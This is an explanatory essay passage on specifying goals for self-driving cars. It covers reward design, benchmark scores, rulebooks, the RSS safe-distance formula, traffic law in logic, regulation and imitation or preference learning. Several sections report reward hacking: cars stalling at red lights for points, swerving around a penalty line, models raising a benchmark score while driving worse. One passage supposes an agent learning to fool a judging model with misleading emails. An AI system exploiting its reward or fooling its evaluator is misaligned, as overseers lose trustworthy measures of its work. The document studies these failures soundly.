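There were only two raters, both of them authors, and none of the tasks involved driving. But the scripted programs show that the fault was in the benchmark's score, so a better search for reward functions would not have corrected it. Designers can also use search to find a score's weaknesses. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a method that finds situations in which a draft driving reward leads to bad behaviour, so that the designer can revise the reward. In one such situation, the car crashed on a fairly empty road with two other vehicles, although ordinary measures of difficulty had predicted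 no trouble.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats any written reward only as evidence of what its designer wanted in the situations the designer had in mind. In an unfamiliar situation, the software plans cautiously, allowing for other things the designer might have meant.

### Have the newer rewards improved?

Some designers have responded to these problems by simplifying the score. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) began with Roach, a popular driving program whose reward included points for matching a desired speed. At a red light the desired speed is zero, so a waiting car collected points at no risk. The simulator's lights had long red phases and short green ones, and some cars learned to stay stopped through the green and wait for the next red. Many later stopped doing this but still slowed down as they approached a green light.

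Jaeger and colleagues replaced this with a reward based on the percentage of the route the car completes at each step:

reward = route completed × soft penalties − T

The soft penalties are factors between 0 and 1, so speeding reduces the reward for progress. A serious infraction ends the drive, and a collision or red-light violation also subtracts T = 1 point. A route has only 100 points to collect, so the car gains nothing by waiting or circling. When the researchers quadrupled the experience used for each training update, the average driving score under the old reward fell from 34 to 2, as the cars stayed still on many routes, while the score under the new reward rose from 21 to 38. With far more training, the new reward's score reached 64, although a program with hand-written rules scored 73.

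The new reward closes the loophole but fails the second check, because a crash halfway along the route scores 50 − 1 = 49, while staying parked scores 0. Jaeger and colleagues kept the penalty small so that beginners wouldn't be punished for starting to drive. A complete route with no infractions still earns the most, which is a good defence of the reward if such a drive is possible. If the road is sheet ice and a crash is nearly certain, the car should stay parked, but this reward still favours setting off.

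Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, also used small crash penalties. They trained cars on a detailed map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to use the software in a real vehicle. In self-play, copies of the same program control all the moving cars and learn by driving among one another. The researchers varied the penalties from car to car to produce both careful and reckless drivers. At the strictest setting, a car loses 2 points for a collision at 10 metres per second. It earns 0.25 points for each waypoint it reaches, about every five seconds. Counting only these two terms, a car earns back the penalty in about 40 seconds, so at that speed it would break even with one crash about every 400 metres.

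Small penalties can still produce careful driving in simulation. Gigaflow, an earlier self-play system with similar rewards, reportedly averaged more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents in which a car collided or left the road. But cars trained by self-play can come to rely on how the other cars behave. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) reports that such cars caused almost no collisions among traffic like themselves, but did badly when a standard traffic formula controlled the other vehicles. Adding terms for comfort and lane position to a simple reward didn't solve the problem. The paper calls Gigaflow's mixture of differently rewarded drivers a good remedy.

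The Tartu cars also learned to exploit a new loophole. The software penalised a car for crossing a red line at a traffic light, but the line covered only the lane that entered the junction. Some cars avoided the penalty by swinging into the oncoming lane and driving around the end of the line. Sisask and colleagues watched 110 red-light violations in a benchmark and attributed about 16% to this trick. Most of the others happened because the benchmark, unlike the training software, penalised cars that had already crossed the line when the light turned red.

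The researchers included no penalty for failing to stop at stop signs because the Tartu map didn't distinguish them from give-way signs, which are much more common there. The cars learned the rule the reward described, which was sensible for give-way signs, and usually stopped only if another vehicle was coming. In 62% of the 117 stop-sign violations the researchers watched, there was nobody the car needed to yield to, but in 14% the car created a dangerous situation.

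### Simulator scores as training targets

Many developers now avoid inventing a reward by training on the score from a public benchmark. One of the most popular is NAVSIM, which takes recorded traffic scenes and simulates four seconds of the car's planned path. *DriveReward* (2026) gives the formula:

score = NC × DAC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × C) / 12

NC measures whether the car avoids causing a collision, and DAC measures whether it stays on the drivable part of the road. EP measures progress, TTC measures whether the car keeps enough time to avoid a collision, and C measures comfort. Each score is between 0 and 1. As *Driving on Registers* (2026) explains, a car can trade comfort for progress because the formula adds them, but it can't make up for a zero in NC or DAC because the formula multiplies by them.

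This passes the check that most of the older rewards failed. A car that sits still when it could safely move scores 7/12, or about 0.58. A car at fault for hitting another vehicle scores 0, and one that hits a stationary object scores at most 0.5. But the third check gives a poor result. If a perfect drive scores 1 and a crash 0, driving has the same average score as staying parked when p = 7/12, which means crashing in five of every twelve four-second scenes. A training target needs a realistic penalty for crashes, but NAVSIM's designers built it to compare driving programs, which doesn't require one.

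Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Score Becomes the Target*, tested whether higher scores still mean better driving once developers train on them. The original formula ignores whether the car is going the right way along its lane. Zhu and colleagues built 42 pairs of paths that were alike in what the formula scores, but one path in each pair went the wrong way for an average of 8.8 metres. The average difference in score between the two paths was about 0.00002.

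Training a driving model to raise its score can make it drive worse in ways the score doesn't measure. Training on NAVSIM's score raised one version of the driving model ReCogDrive from 0.863 to 0.905, but the model kept to the correct direction less often and its planned paths became more than three times as jittery. Another model, NoRD, started from a much lower score, so it had more ordinary mistakes to correct. It improved on the score and on nearly everything else the researchers measured. Training on a flawed score can therefore improve driving, particularly at first, but researchers need other measurements to tell whether it has.

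The gains also depended on how the simulator moved the car. In one version, a simulated controller followed the planned path as a real car would, smoothing out sudden changes. In the other, the car moved exactly as planned. The table shows how optimising for a score changed five systems' results on the same 288 difficult scenes. Four had further training, and TOAD searched for high-scoring paths while driving.

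| System | Change with the simulated controller | Change when the car follows the plan exactly |
|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, smaller version | +0.218 | −0.236 |
| ReCogDrive, larger version | +0.158 | −0.200 |
| Qwen-Drive | +0.136 | −0.388 |
| NoRD | +0.186 | +0.156 |
| TOAD | +0.073 | +0.093 |

When Qwen-Drive's plans were followed exactly, training increased the number of times it left the road from 26 to 111. It repeatedly planned to slow down, then replaced the plan with a faster one half a second later. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the controller may have hidden faults in the plans, but they haven't isolated the cause. Real cars have controllers, so the losses in the last column don't predict performance on real roads, but they do show that a developer who changes the controller should test the whole system again.

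NAVSIM's second version fixes some of this. It multiplies the score by a term for driving in the right direction and adds terms for lane keeping and further measures of comfort. When Zhu and colleagues ran the full version 2 test, the gains of ReCogDrive and Qwen-Drive were no longer distinguishable from zero, but NoRD kept its gain.

Developers have also changed how they train on these scores. *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer* (2025) reports that a car trained only on the safety terms scored 72.0 out of 100, and that adding a progress term raised this to 82.4. *HAD* (2026) reports that treating each term as a separate reward raised the score from 87.8 to 88.6. Both papers measure success by the benchmark's own score, so their results can't show anything the benchmark leaves out. *DriveReward* tries to fill such gaps with a model that judges whether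 a path is legal and follows the route command, but developers then have to check that model too.

Even after engineers have listed every term in the score, they still have to choose the weights. NAVSIM's original formula gives progress and a safe time margin a weight of 5 each, so a car that cuts in dangerously close loses no more than a car that fails to move. Engineers who don't accept that tradeoff can rank the rules by priority instead of adding up their scores.

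## Writing the goal as ranked rules and safe distances

A rulebook lists a car's rules in order of priority, so no gain on a lower rule can make up for breaking a higher one. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), Censi, Slutsky and colleagues describe how they used rulebooks at nuTonomy, which was developing self-driving taxis.

Each rule is a function r(x) that measures how badly an outcome x breaks the rule, with 0 meaning full compliance. Censi and colleagues prefer measuring the degree of violation to a yes or no, because a car sometimes has to break a rule and should then break it as little as possible. For a speed limit of 45 km/h, the function could multiply the time the car spends above the limit by its greatest excess speed. For collisions with people, the function could measure the kinetic energy that reaches their bodies, so that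 a car that can't avoid a crash still brakes as hard as it can.

The ranking determines which of two outcomes is better. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x breaks more badly than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule that x breaks less badly.

### Passing a parked van

Suppose a van is parked in a lane with a solid centre line, and a self-driving car comes up behind it. The car can take one of four paths, adapted from an example by Censi and colleagues.

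| Path | Blocked by the van? | Crosses the line? | Too close to the van? | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop right behind the van | Yes | No | Yes | Shortest |
| Squeeze past inside the lane | No | No | Yes | Short |
| Cross the line | No | Yes | No | Longer |
| Swing wide across the line | No | Yes | No | Longest |

The engineers rank getting past the van highest and keeping the path short lowest. They put staying inside the line and keeping clear of the van in between, without ranking those two against each other. A full rulebook would also rank avoiding collisions above all of these, so the car would wait for oncoming traffic.

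Under this ranking, any path that gets past the van is better than stopping behind it. Crossing the line is better than swinging wide because it is shorter and the two paths are otherwise equal. But the rulebook doesn't rank squeezing past against crossing the line, because squeezing past breaks the clearance rule, crossing breaks the line rule, and neither rule has priority.

Censi and colleagues see such gaps as useful, because regulators can fix the priorities that matter to the public and leave the rest to manufacturers. The car still has to take one path, so its developers must complete the ranking. When Censi and colleagues tried both rankings with nuTonomy's planner, the planned path crossed the line if clearance ranked higher, and stayed in the lane but passed closer to the van if the line ranked higher. Crossing the line is safer for someone climbing out of the van but riskier for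 an oncoming motorcyclist.

The order of the rules can matter even more in a crash. In another experiment, Censi and colleagues had two vehicles suddenly appear to the planner about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, when the car was going too fast to stop. With all collisions ranked equally, the car swerved into the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more room to slow down. When the researchers made it a higher priority to avoid collisions that would be the car's fault than those that would be someone else's, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle coming the wrong way. That ranking reduces the company's liability but makes the impact faster. Censi and colleagues think priorities like these should be set by national or global regulation after public debate, not by engineers.

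NuTonomy's cars used about 15 rules within a limited area. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals, in roughly a dozen priority groups. A team of engineers can manage that many, which supports the view that people can state a narrow goal well. But Censi and colleagues considered the order of the groups open to discussion, apart from human safety at the top.

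### What a strict ranking costs

A strict ranking removes the need to decide how many minutes of delay are worth one scratched door, but it can give absurd results. If keeping clearance ranks above staying off the line and the required clearance is 1.5 metres, a car that could pass the van at 1.49 metres without touching the line has to cross the line to gain the last centimetre.

The problem is worse for a rule to minimise the probability of a collision. Every trip carries some risk, so the car follows this rule best by staying parked, and no benefit to the passenger can outweigh the risk. Designers can avoid this by counting risk as a violation only above a certain level. But they must then choose that level, which is much the same decision as setting the crash penalty in a reward function.

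A ranked system can also include weights, since Censi and colleagues let engineers merge rules of equal rank into a weighted sum. In one of their experiments, the car had to change lanes before a junction, and its path depended on the relative weights given to sharp turns and late lane changes. Ranking therefore protects the most important rules from being traded away, but engineers still have to choose numbers.

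### The safe following distance

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, who worked at the driving-technology company Mobileye, proposed a model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). RSS interprets the duty of care, the legal principle that people should take reasonable care when their actions could harm others, and aims to express it in numbers.

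Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues thought that test mileage alone could never show that a car was safe enough. By their figures, human driving causes about one death per million hours, and the public would expect machines to be a thousand times safer. Showing that would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and engineers would have to start again whenever they changed the software. The researchers wanted instead to prove that a car would never cause a crash. They couldn't prove that it would never be in one, because a car surrounded by others on a motorway can't stop them from hitting it.

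RSS formalises five rules: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on right of way, take care where visibility is limited, and avoid any crash you can avoid without causing another. For two cars travelling in the same direction, the minimum safe gap is

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max)

or zero if the result is negative. The symbols mean:

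- v_r and v_f: the speeds of the rear car and the front car
- ρ: the rear car's response time
- a: the most the rear car might accelerate during that time
- b_min: the braking that the rear car will at least achieve after responding
- b_max: the hardest braking that the rear car expects from the front car

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it starts to brake, and the third gives its braking distance. The last term subtracts the distance the front car covers while stopping.

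Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 3 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². If b_min = 4 m/s², the gap is

10 + 0.4 + 57.8 − 25 = about 43 metres

If b_min = 8 m/s², the braking distance halves and the gap is

10 + 0.4 + 28.9 − 25 = about 14 metres

The choice of b_min affects how people share the road. A car with the 14-metre gap must be ready to brake as hard as most cars can, and braking that hard throws its passengers forward and gives the driver behind less time to react. A car with the 43-metre gap can brake gently, but other drivers will keep cutting in, and fewer cars will fit on the road. If all cars were five metres long and kept exactly the minimum gap, a lane would carry about 3,700 cars an hour with the short gap and 1,500 with the long one.

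Setting b_max involves a similar choice. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that if b_max were infinite, a car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still. In the example, this would increase the gap from 43 metres to 68. They argue that regulators should set these values, because the values determine what drivers may assume about one another. RSS permits assertive driving and forbids aggressive driving, and *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) points out that the boundary between them depends on what a particular society accepts.

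### Traffic law as logic

Most traffic rules are harder to reduce to a distance. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) describes them as "fuzzy and not well defined". The paper writes the rules for dual carriageways in linear temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic, and tests them on a public dataset of traffic. Software can use such rules to plan a path or to check afterwards whether a car obeyed the law.

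Britain's Highway Code, for example, lets a driver cross a solid white centre line to pass a stationary vehicle, if this is necessary and the road is clear. Leaving out the code's other exceptions, an engineer could write this as

G(crosses_line → (passing_stationary_vehicle ∧ necessary ∧ road_clear))

G means "always", the arrow means "only if" here, and ∧ means "and". The formula means that whenever the car is crossing the line, it is passing a stationary vehicle, needs to cross and has a clear road.

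The logic is exact, but the engineer still has to define each term. A van queuing at a red light is also stationary, so a careless definition of "stationary" would let the car overtake the whole queue. The engineer also has to specify how far the road must be clear. If passing the van takes six seconds and oncoming traffic travels at 20 m/s, the road must be clear for at least 120 metres beyond the point where the car returns to its lane, plus a margin the engineer considers reasonable.

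Many rules also involve time limits, which linear temporal logic can't express. *TR2MTL* (2024), which describes a method for translating traffic rules with a language model, therefore uses metric temporal logic. In that logic, an engineer could write

G(cut_in → F[0,3] safe_gap)

to require that whenever another car cuts in, the self-driving car restores a safe gap within three seconds. A court might only ask whether the driver restored the gap within a reasonable time. The engineer has to replace "reasonable" with a number, and the formal rule may then condemn a driver whom a court would excuse, or excuse one whom a court would condemn. Courts can also change what counts as reasonable through their decisions, whereas the number stays at three until someone edits it.

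Writing rules formally makes contradictions easier to find. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) proposes turning each rule into a timed automaton, a diagram of states and clocks, and running several together to see whether they conflict. For instance, a duty to stop for a school bus might conflict with a duty to keep a junction clear. The check can reveal such a conflict before a car encounters it, but people still have to decide which rule has priority.

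### How current law states the goal

In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. The UK government's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* describes this as a legal benchmark already used for human drivers. This standard is higher than that of the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk or distracted.

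The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation that opened on 17 June, proposes ten principles for applying the standard. They include obeying traffic law, responding to hazards, driving predictably and taking special care around vulnerable road users. An earlier call for evidence had produced no clear definition of careful and competent driving. The government decided against a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Early fleets would be too small to provide reliable statistics, and officials have to authorise vehicles before knowing how often they crash.

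The draft doesn't rank the ten principles. If a car brakes hard for something that might be a child, it responds to a hazard but becomes less predictable to the driver behind. Most people would want the car to brake, but they may disagree about how likely it has to be that the object is a child. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*.

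The UN regulation uses almost the same standard, a "competent and careful human driver". After the June 2026 vote, the United Nations (2026) notified countries of draft Regulation No. 185 on 30 July and gave them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, it will take effect when that period ends in early 2027. A parallel global technical regulation covers countries such as the US, which belong to a different agreement. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each of those countries must start its own process for adopting the rules.

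According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the UN rules rely less on pass/fail tests than on the maker's safety management, its monitoring of cars in use and its safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe. Under proposed guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, makers would be expected to explain how they decide what a competent and careful driver would do, but no method would be treated as better than another. Two companies could therefore meet the same regulation with different ideas of good driving. This leaves room for new technology but makes the companies responsible for much of the specification.

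The regulation forbids unreasonable disruption of traffic, and a British proposal of April 2026 would revise the guidance on what this means. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) reports that the revision clarifies that a car may join from a slip road, slow down for traffic lights or wait to turn, even if other drivers have to adjust their speed. Someone turning the rule into software might need to be told this, even though a human driver hardly would.

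Regulators have set exact distances for simpler systems. UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, covers automated lane keeping. At 60 km/h, it requires a gap of 1.6 seconds, or 26.7 metres, according to the text on Lexploria, a legal research site. With the other values from the example above, the RSS formula gives 33 metres at that speed if b_min is 4 m/s² and 12 metres if it is 8 m/s². A b_min of about 4.7 m/s² would match the regulation. According to GlobalAutoRegs, an expert from Korea noted in 2021 that the time gaps followed traffic rules and the braking values came from another UN regulation. For situations it doesn't specify, Regulation 157 also uses the competent and careful driver as its standard.

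IEEE 2846, a standard from the engineering association IEEE (2022), lists the minimum assumptions about other road users that developers of models such as RSS must consider. For example, a model has to allow for how hard the car in front might brake. A companion document from IEEE (2024) gives methods for choosing and checking the values for these assumptions. IEEE's *May 2026 Status Report* (2026) announced an amendment that adds scenarios and types of road user. It also lists the committee's eight active voting members, which are all companies, including Waymo, Nvidia and Uber. Regulators occasionally attend as observers. This process is less public than the debate Censi and colleagues wanted.

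### What the proofs guarantee

The RSS proof works by induction. A car starts with a safe gap. If the gap becomes unsafe, the car may accelerate at no more than *a* during its response time, and must then brake at *b_min* or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The formula for the safe gap ensures that the car can't hit the one in front during this response, so it either returns to a safe gap or stands still until there is one. When several cars are nearby, the car calculates an acceleration limit for each and obeys the strictest.

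*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about moving systems, to prove this result for following and braking. The proof also holds for the Python code that the researchers generated from the model. The proof is a much stronger result than a good simulator score because it covers every speed and gap that the model allows.

The safe distance still depends on the model's assumptions. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² when b_max is 8, it stops in five metres less than the formula allows for. If the road is wet and the rear car can brake at only 5 m/s², it needs a gap of about 32 metres, not the 14 metres calculated with b_min = 8. Developers can choose more cautious values, but every extra margin makes the car slower or leaves more room for others to cut in.

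The proof also assumes that the car knows where everything is. If its sensors overestimate the front car's speed by 2 m/s, the calculated gap is about five metres too short. The robotaxi that hit an articulated bus had the wrong position for the bus's rear, so even a correct formula would have given the wrong answer. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat sensing as a separate problem and propose using at least two independent systems to detect any object, which engineers can test against recorded data. This helps if the systems fail for different reasons, but heavy snow could blind both at once.

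RSS allows for reasonable mistakes by other drivers, but it rules out all crashes only if everyone follows its rules. A car that obeys RSS completely can still be hit by a driver who doesn't.

### Why a general agent has no equivalent

Censi and colleagues note that rulebooks don't depend on driving. A developer could rank rules for a general AI agent in the same way, provided they can write the function r(x) for each rule. Some of these functions are easy to write, such as a spending limit for an agent that books travel or a ban on changing files outside one folder. It is much harder to measure how badly an email misleads its reader. The developer could ask another AI model to judge this, but the rule would be only as reliable as that model, and the agent might learn to write misleading emails that the model approves.

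The safe-distance formula relies on more specific features of driving. Physics limits what the car in front can do in the next second, braking makes most following situations safer, and the danger usually ends when both cars have stopped. But if an AI agent sends a confidential file to the wrong person, stopping doesn't bring the file back. Nobody can calculate the worst thing the recipient might do with it the way an engineer can calculate a car's shortest stopping distance.

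Self-driving cars also inherited their rules from legislators and courts, which had spent over a century working out how people should perform a fairly small set of manoeuvres on shared roads. A general agent might draft a contract and then reorganise a warehouse. Each profession has its own rules, many of which rely on human judgement, and the agent may also take on tasks that no person has done before. The duty of care extends well beyond driving, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues could turn it into a formula only because reasonable care when following another car depends largely on distance, speed and braking.

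## Learning the goal from drivers, passengers and the public

A court can ask whether a driver left a reasonable gap without saying how many metres that is. Most drivers couldn't give a number either, but they keep such gaps every day, and companies can record how they do it. Developers use these recordings, along with people's opinions of different drives, to train software on goals that nobody has written out in full. But the software can learn the wrong thing from people, and people can disagree with one another or with the law.

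### Copying drivers

The simplest form of imitation learning is behavioural cloning. Developers record each situation s that a driver met and the action a that the driver took. They then adjust a network until it gives the recorded actions a high probability, by maximising the average of

log π(a|s)

where π(a|s) is the probability that the network assigns to action a in situation s. This formula has no term for crashes. A small steering error counts the same on an empty road as beside a wall.

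A classic fault of behavioural cloning is that small errors compound. Good drivers rarely drift towards the kerb, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover. A network that drifts slightly reaches a situation it has seldom seen, where it is likely to make a larger error. Suppose it makes one error per 10,000 decisions in familiar situations, and a trip takes 1,000 decisions. The car averages 0.1 errors per trip if it recovers from each error at once, but about 48 if it never recovers and every decision after the first error is also wrong. Without recovery, doubling the length of the trip would roughly quadruple the number of errors.

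The standard remedy, called DAgger, is to let the network drive, ask an expert what to do in the situations it gets into, and add the answers to the training data. In a variant called HG-DAgger, a person takes over the controls and demonstrates the correction.

The other classic fault is relying on the wrong cue. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns from camera images showing both the road and the dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking almost perfectly, so the network may learn to brake only when the light is already on. If it does, it fails to brake for a pedestrian when it is driving. A network trained on images without the dashboard has to rely on the pedestrian as its cue, and it drives better.

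Ordinary tests can miss this fault, because the light also predicts braking in the recordings that developers set aside for testing. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained two networks in a realistic video game, one with a history of the car's recent positions and one without. The network with the history was better at predicting what the human driver did next. But when it drove, it covered only about half the distance that the other network did and had nearly twice as many collisions, although the number of collisions varied widely. The delivery drone's driveway habit had a similar cause, since the driveway and the landing marker always appeared together in training.

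A network trained to imitate a driver is especially likely to rely too much on the driver's own past actions. If a driver waits 30 seconds at a red light and the software records ten moments a second, it collects about 300 examples of a stationary car staying put and one of it moving off. A network that receives the car's speed as an input can therefore learn that a stopped car should stay stopped. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addresses the more general copycat problem, in which a network repeats its previous action.

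De Haan and colleagues train a single network that can work with any subset of its inputs. With ten possible cues, there are 1,024 subsets. They then find the right subset by letting the network drive with different ones, or by asking an expert about situations where the subsets lead to different actions. In tests on video games and simple control tasks, this method needed far fewer questions to the expert than DAgger. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) still calls wrong cues "a standing hazard" of imitation, and says each version of the problem has needed its own fix unless developers used the expensive remedy of asking an expert throughout.

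### Adding a penalty for crashes

At Waymo and Google, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, combined copying with a simple reward. Their training maximised

expected total reward + λ × average log π(a|s)

where λ sets the importance of copying. The reward only subtracts points when the car comes within a metre of another vehicle or the edge of the road. At 40 centimetres from another vehicle, for example, the car loses 0.6 points. Lu and colleagues left everything else, including comfort and traffic rules, to imitation. They didn't have to decide how many kilometres of progress were worth a crash, because the reward gave no points for progress. But they still had to choose λ, which they did by trial.

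The recordings came from over 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco and were cut into ten-second scenes. Lu and colleagues trained four kinds of software on the most difficult 10% of scenes and tested all four in simulation. They counted a collision or leaving the road as a failure.

| Training | Failures in the hardest 1% of scenes | Failures in all scenes | Distance covered, compared with the human driver |
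|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Imitation with practice in the simulator | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Reward alone | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Imitation and reward | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

In the hardest scenes, adding the reward cut failures by 38% compared with the better imitation method. Recordings of dangerous situations are scarce, so a penalty helps most in those situations. It didn't help across all scenes, and the car made less progress. A small reward for progress recovered much of the lost distance without making the car much less safe.

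The other vehicles in the simulator replayed their recorded movements and didn't react to the car. Lu and colleagues examined 40 failures of the combined method and found that in 15 of them, another vehicle had hit the car because the car wasn't where the human driver had been in the recording. On a real road, some of the other drivers would have braked.

### Inferring a reward from choices

In inverse reinforcement learning, software works backwards from what people do to a reward function that would explain it. The car can then plan with that reward in places where nobody recorded a driver. But many rewards explain the same behaviour. A driver who never speeds may care about safety or may only want to avoid fines, and the difference shows only where there are no speed cameras. Even a reward of zero for everything fits any recording, since every action would then be equally good.

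Researchers therefore need an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is that people make mistakes, but that they choose an option with a higher reward R more often, with a probability proportional to exp(R). For two options, this gives

P(B over A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R_B − R_A)))

Suppose a car has to change lanes. In lane change A, it moves at once and leaves a one-second gap to the car behind. In lane change B, it waits eight seconds and leaves a two-second gap. If each second of gap is worth 2 points and each second of waiting costs 0.1, then

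R_A = 2 × 1 − 0.1 × 0 = 2.0

R_B = 2 × 2 − 0.1 × 8 = 3.2

The difference is 1.2, so the formula predicts that people will choose B about 77% of the time.

To learn the reward, software runs this calculation in reverse. If 90 out of 100 people choose B, its reward must exceed the other option's by the natural logarithm of 90/10, or about 2.2. If the penalty for waiting is still 0.1, each second of gap must be worth 3.0 points. But a penalty of 0.2 and a value of 3.8 would fit equally well, so the developers need more comparisons, with other combinations of gaps and waits.

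In preference learning, people compare examples of driving and pick the better one, and a formula turns their choices into a reward. Because they don't have to drive, they can judge manoeuvres they couldn't perform themselves. Companies also use this method to train chatbots.

The formula has two weaknesses that matter for safety. It depends only on the difference between two rewards, so a choice between two lane changes doesn't reveal whether both were fine or both reckless. To find out, developers have to include an option such as staying in the lane. The formula also treats mistakes as random. If most people underestimate how fast a motorcycle is approaching, the software will learn their misjudgement as a preference for small gaps.

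### Tuning driving models on preferences

Developers now use preferences to adjust driving models that have already learned by imitation. According to *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of such methods, they usually skip the separate reward function and train the model directly on pairs of paths. The most common technique is direct preference optimisation (DPO). It uses the choice formula, but replaces the reward of a path with

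R(path) = β × log[π(path) / π₀(path)]

Here π₀ is the model before tuning, π is the model being tuned, and β is a setting the developers choose. Suppose β = 1 and tuning has doubled the probability of the preferred path and halved that of the other. The difference in reward is then log 4, and the formula gives the preferred path an 80% chance of winning the comparison. Training keeps raising this percentage across all the pairs.

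Asking people to compare thousands of paths is expensive, so *VL-DPO* (Xu, Jerfel and colleagues, 2026) had a general model that processes images and text compare them instead. The driving model produced several possible paths for each scene, the general model picked the better ones, and the researchers tuned the driving model on those choices. They then tested it on human ratings from a public Waymo dataset. Its human rating score was 11.94% higher than before tuning, and its average distance from the reference paths was 10.01% lower. This is good evidence that the general model's choices resemble people's. However, the ratings were of planned paths, so they don't show how the car would handle situations created by its own driving.

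Other developers build the pairs from a formula. *DriveDPO* (2025) combines each path's similarity to human driving with a safety score from a simulator, so that a path that looks human but would cause a crash loses the comparison. This brings back some of the problems of hand-written scores. *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) drops the pairs and treats each path individually as a good or bad example, so it can use paths that have no natural partner. Wrong cues can also mislead preference learning. The 2026 survey describes CPO++, which makes this less likely by altering what the model perceives during tuning.

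Guan and colleagues warn that people's ratings depend on the instructions they receive and on how the scene is presented. A person might judge one of two paths to be safer but prefer to ride along the other. The company has to decide which question to ask, and that decision becomes part of the car's goal.

### Treating a written reward as evidence

Writing a reward function is also a kind of human behaviour, and software can learn from it in the same way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this inverse reward design. In their example, an engineer named Alice writes a reward for a robot that has to reach a target quickly, preferably on dirt paths rather than grass. She tests it on maps with only dirt and grass, and it works. The robot later encounters lava, which Alice's reward doesn't penalise, so if it follows the reward exactly as written, it drives into the lava.

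Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that engineers tend to write rewards that work well where they test them:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the resulting behaviour in the tests)

Here β measures how good the engineer is at writing rewards. The choice rule is the same as before, except that the engineer chooses among rewards instead of lane changes. In a test without lava, a reward that penalises lava produces the same behaviour as one that ignores it. Both therefore explain what Alice wrote equally well, so the robot can't conclude that she doesn't mind lava.

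The robot then plans for the worst of the plausible rewards. Suppose engineers have tested a car only on dry roads, with a reward that subtracts one point per second. A flooded street would take 60 seconds and a detour 90, so under the literal reward the street scores −60, the detour scores −90, and the car takes the street. But an extra penalty of 0, 20 or 100 points for floodwater would have made no difference in the dry tests, so all three are plausible. With the 100-point penalty, the flooded street scores −160, so the car takes the detour.

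The same reasoning gives some protection against loopholes. In another of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' tests, the robot had two sensors that always agreed in training. On the new map, some squares registered as the target on only one sensor. The cautious robot went to a square that registered on both. A cautious delivery drone would look for a marker at the end of a driveway. In the new town, where every marker is on a lawn, it would find none and have to ask for help, which is better than leaving parcels in the wrong place.

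These experiments used small grid maps. The method worked less well when a program first sorted the ground into known types and the engineer's reward depended on that sorting. This made it harder for the robot to work out which rewards the engineer might have meant and how unsure of them to be. The method makes a robot avoid anything unfamiliar, even things that are harmless or good. This would be a serious drawback for a car, which might refuse to drive over a newly painted cycle lane. The method also depends on the software having a reward close to the true one among those it considers.

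*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the idea by having the engineer write a separate reward for each setting, such as one for motorways and another for streets near schools. The software then infers a single true reward that would explain them all. This could be easier than writing a single reward to cover every road, but the inferred reward still gives little guidance in settings the engineer didn't consider.

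### Planning around other drivers

A car can also use an inferred reward to predict what other people will do. Planning software usually forecasts the paths of other vehicles and then keeps the car out of their way. *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) instead describes a planner that accounts for how other drivers will respond to the car. It models each driver as maximising a reward learned from human driving, and chooses the car's action by predicting the driver's best response.

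A conventional planner changes lanes by waiting and merging behind the other car, but the planner that Sadigh and colleagues built merges in front because it predicts that the other driver will brake. When they gave the car the goal of moving a driver into a particular lane, it blocked the other two lanes. At a junction, it backed up slightly to get the other driver to go first. Nobody had programmed these manoeuvres. In a user study, people responded roughly as the researchers had planned.

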